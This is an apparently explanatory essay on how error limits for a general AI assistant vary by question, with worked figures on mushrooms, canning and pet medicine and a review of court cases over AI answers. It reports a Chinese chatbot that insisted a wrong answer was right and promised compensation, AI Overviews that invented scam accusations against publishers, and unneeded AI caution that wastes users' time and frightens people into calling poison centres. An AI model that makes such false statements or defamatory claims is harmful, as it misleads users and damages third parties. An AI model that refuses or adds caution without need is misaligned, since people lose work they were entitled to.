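A general assistant has no single intended use, so its error limit has to be set for each question rather than for the product as a whole. The break-even formula gives very different limits for questions that one person could ask on the same afternoon. The figures are illustrative, and the loss from a wrong answer is an average over all wrong answers, including harmless ones.

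| Question | Value of a right answer | Cost of a wrong answer | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this garden flower? | $0.50 | $0.50 | 50% |
| How hot should the oven be for this cake? | $1 | $5 | 17% |
| How do I rewire this light switch? | $100 | $10,000 | 1% |
| How much of this painkiller can my dog have? | $20 | $5,000 | 0.4% |
| How long do I process these jars of beans? | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
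| Can I eat this wild mushroom? | $10 | $100,000 | 0.01% |

The error rate for the mushroom question is the share of poisonous mushrooms among those the assistant calls edible. In the forager example, that share was 1.3%, or 130 times the break-even rate of 0.01%. Even if an assistant met that limit, confirming it would take about 30,000 verdicts without an error. The developer should therefore prevent the assistant from declaring any wild mushroom safe to eat. The assistant could still name the most likely species and its poisonous lookalikes, which is what someone learning about mushrooms wants.

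Other risky questions need different safeguards. The assistant can require more confidence before it answers, or take canning times from a food safety agency's tested recipes instead of relying on memory. It can also ask for missing details, such as a dog's weight and what other medicines it takes, or refer the owner to a vet.

All of this depends on recognising which questions are risky. Suppose 1% of a million questions are risky, and the assistant recognises 95% of those but also treats 2% of the harmless ones as risky. Suppose also that it gets 0.1% of questions wrong when it takes extra care and 5% when it doesn't.

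| | Questions | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and recognised | 9,500 | 0.1% | 9.5 |
| Risky but missed | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| All risky questions | 10,000 | 0.35% | 34.5 |

The few risky questions that the assistant fails to recognise cause almost three quarters of the dangerous errors. Even if it never made a mistake on the ones it recognised, its error rate on risky questions would be 0.25%, well above the 0.1% limit for canning. Evaluators therefore have to include risky questions that look harmless, such as "How long should I boil green beans?", which could come from someone cooking dinner or someone canning the beans. They also have to count errors on all risky questions, not just those the assistant recognised.

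Extra care also wastes some of the user's time. In this example, the assistant treats 19,800 harmless questions as risky, so about two thirds of its caution is unnecessary. If each of those cases costs the user $1 in lost time, the total is $19,800. The assistant also avoids about 465 dangerous errors, which at $5,000 each would cost $2.3 million. The caution is worthwhile, but the assistant can lower its cost by asking a question instead of refusing. Here, it would only need to ask whether the beans are for dinner or for storage.

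Quesma's results show the same tradeoff. When the models could answer freely, GPT-6 Astra named the right species for 32% of the poisonous mushrooms, down from 54% when it had to guess. Its responses included a request for more evidence, such as a photograph of the underside, every time its guess was wrong, but also 88% of the time when it was right. That caution is sensible if the user plans to eat the mushroom, but tiresome if they only want to identify one in a photograph.

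Misjudging the stakes can also frighten people who are in no danger. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that thousands of people, anxious after searching with AI, have been jamming the phone lines of French poison centres since the summer. The example in its headline is someone asking whether eating mould is serious. *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) reports that calls have risen by as much as 140%. If AI is the cause, its caution harms people who have really been poisoned and can't get through. An everyday assistant, like a chatbot giving medical advice, therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as on false reassurance.

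### Do warnings shift responsibility?

Google puts a notice under its AI Overviews that the answers may include mistakes. The same notice appears under right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. If an Overview saves two minutes but takes five to check, a user who checks every one would be better off without them. And if the linked pages don't support the answer, the user has to start a new search to check it.

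A specific warning is more useful than a general one. A user who reads "This looks like a field mushroom, but a young death cap can look the same" learns what could go wrong and what to check. An adult who eats the mushroom despite that warning can fairly bear some of the responsibility, but the warning doesn't excuse a developer who advertises the tool for finding food.

Courts have treated warnings differently. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes a Chinese case in which a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. The court held that the promise didn't bind the provider, because an AI is not a legal person, and that the provider was liable only if it was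 at fault. The provider had warned users about the chatbot's limitations and taken steps to reduce fabrication, and the student hadn't shown actual harm.

The warning was therefore only one of several reasons for the ruling, so the ruling doesn't show that a warning alone would protect a company whose chatbot caused a real loss. In the Air Canada case, the customer had lost money, and the tribunal rejected the argument that he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page.

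The Regional Court of Munich went further in 2026 and issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about two local publishers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The Overviews had linked the publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) explains that the court treated the Overviews as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results, because the AI had written claims that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that users could check the results, but the court didn't accept that this was their responsibility.

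The ruling is provisional, and a higher court could still overturn it. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Google had told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews were accurate, but even if that is true, it may not help the two publishers.

Techdirt warns that companies might withdraw AI services from countries that follow the Munich court, since no system is always right. That would be a loss if courts awarded large sums for trivial errors. But if a service becomes unprofitable only because it has to pay for the harm it causes, its error rate was already above the break-even rate.

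### People who never used the tool

AI Overviews harmed the Munich publishers through its answers to other people's questions. The publishers hadn't chosen to use it, and a warning to the person searching gave them no way to protect themselves. A guest who eats mushrooms that a host identified with a chatbot hasn't chosen to rely on AI either, nor has a tenant who moves into a house that the last owner rewired with a chatbot's help. The user's consent is one of the main reasons for tolerating errors in hobby use, but it doesn't cover harm to these other people.

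A warning can still protect a third party if it stops the reader from believing a false claim. Cai describes a journalist who asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and got a summary falsely stating that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had received warnings about errors and hadn't believed the claim.

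Ordinary readers have less reason to investigate. Suppose 1,000 potential customers see an Overview that wrongly links a small publisher to scams. Even if 90% of them check the claim and reject it, the other 100 may buy elsewhere. If they do, and each would have spent $50, the publisher loses $5,000 in sales, while the customers lose so little that they never complain. User ratings and complaints therefore wouldn't reveal the error.

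A general assistant should apply one of its strictest error limits to accusations against named people and businesses, and should accuse them only when a linked source makes the same accusation. Checking for this would probably have caught the claims in the Munich case, because none of the linked pages connected the publishers to the scams. The developer should also give people who don't use the assistant a quick way to report false claims about themselves. In the Munich case, the publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop before they went to court.
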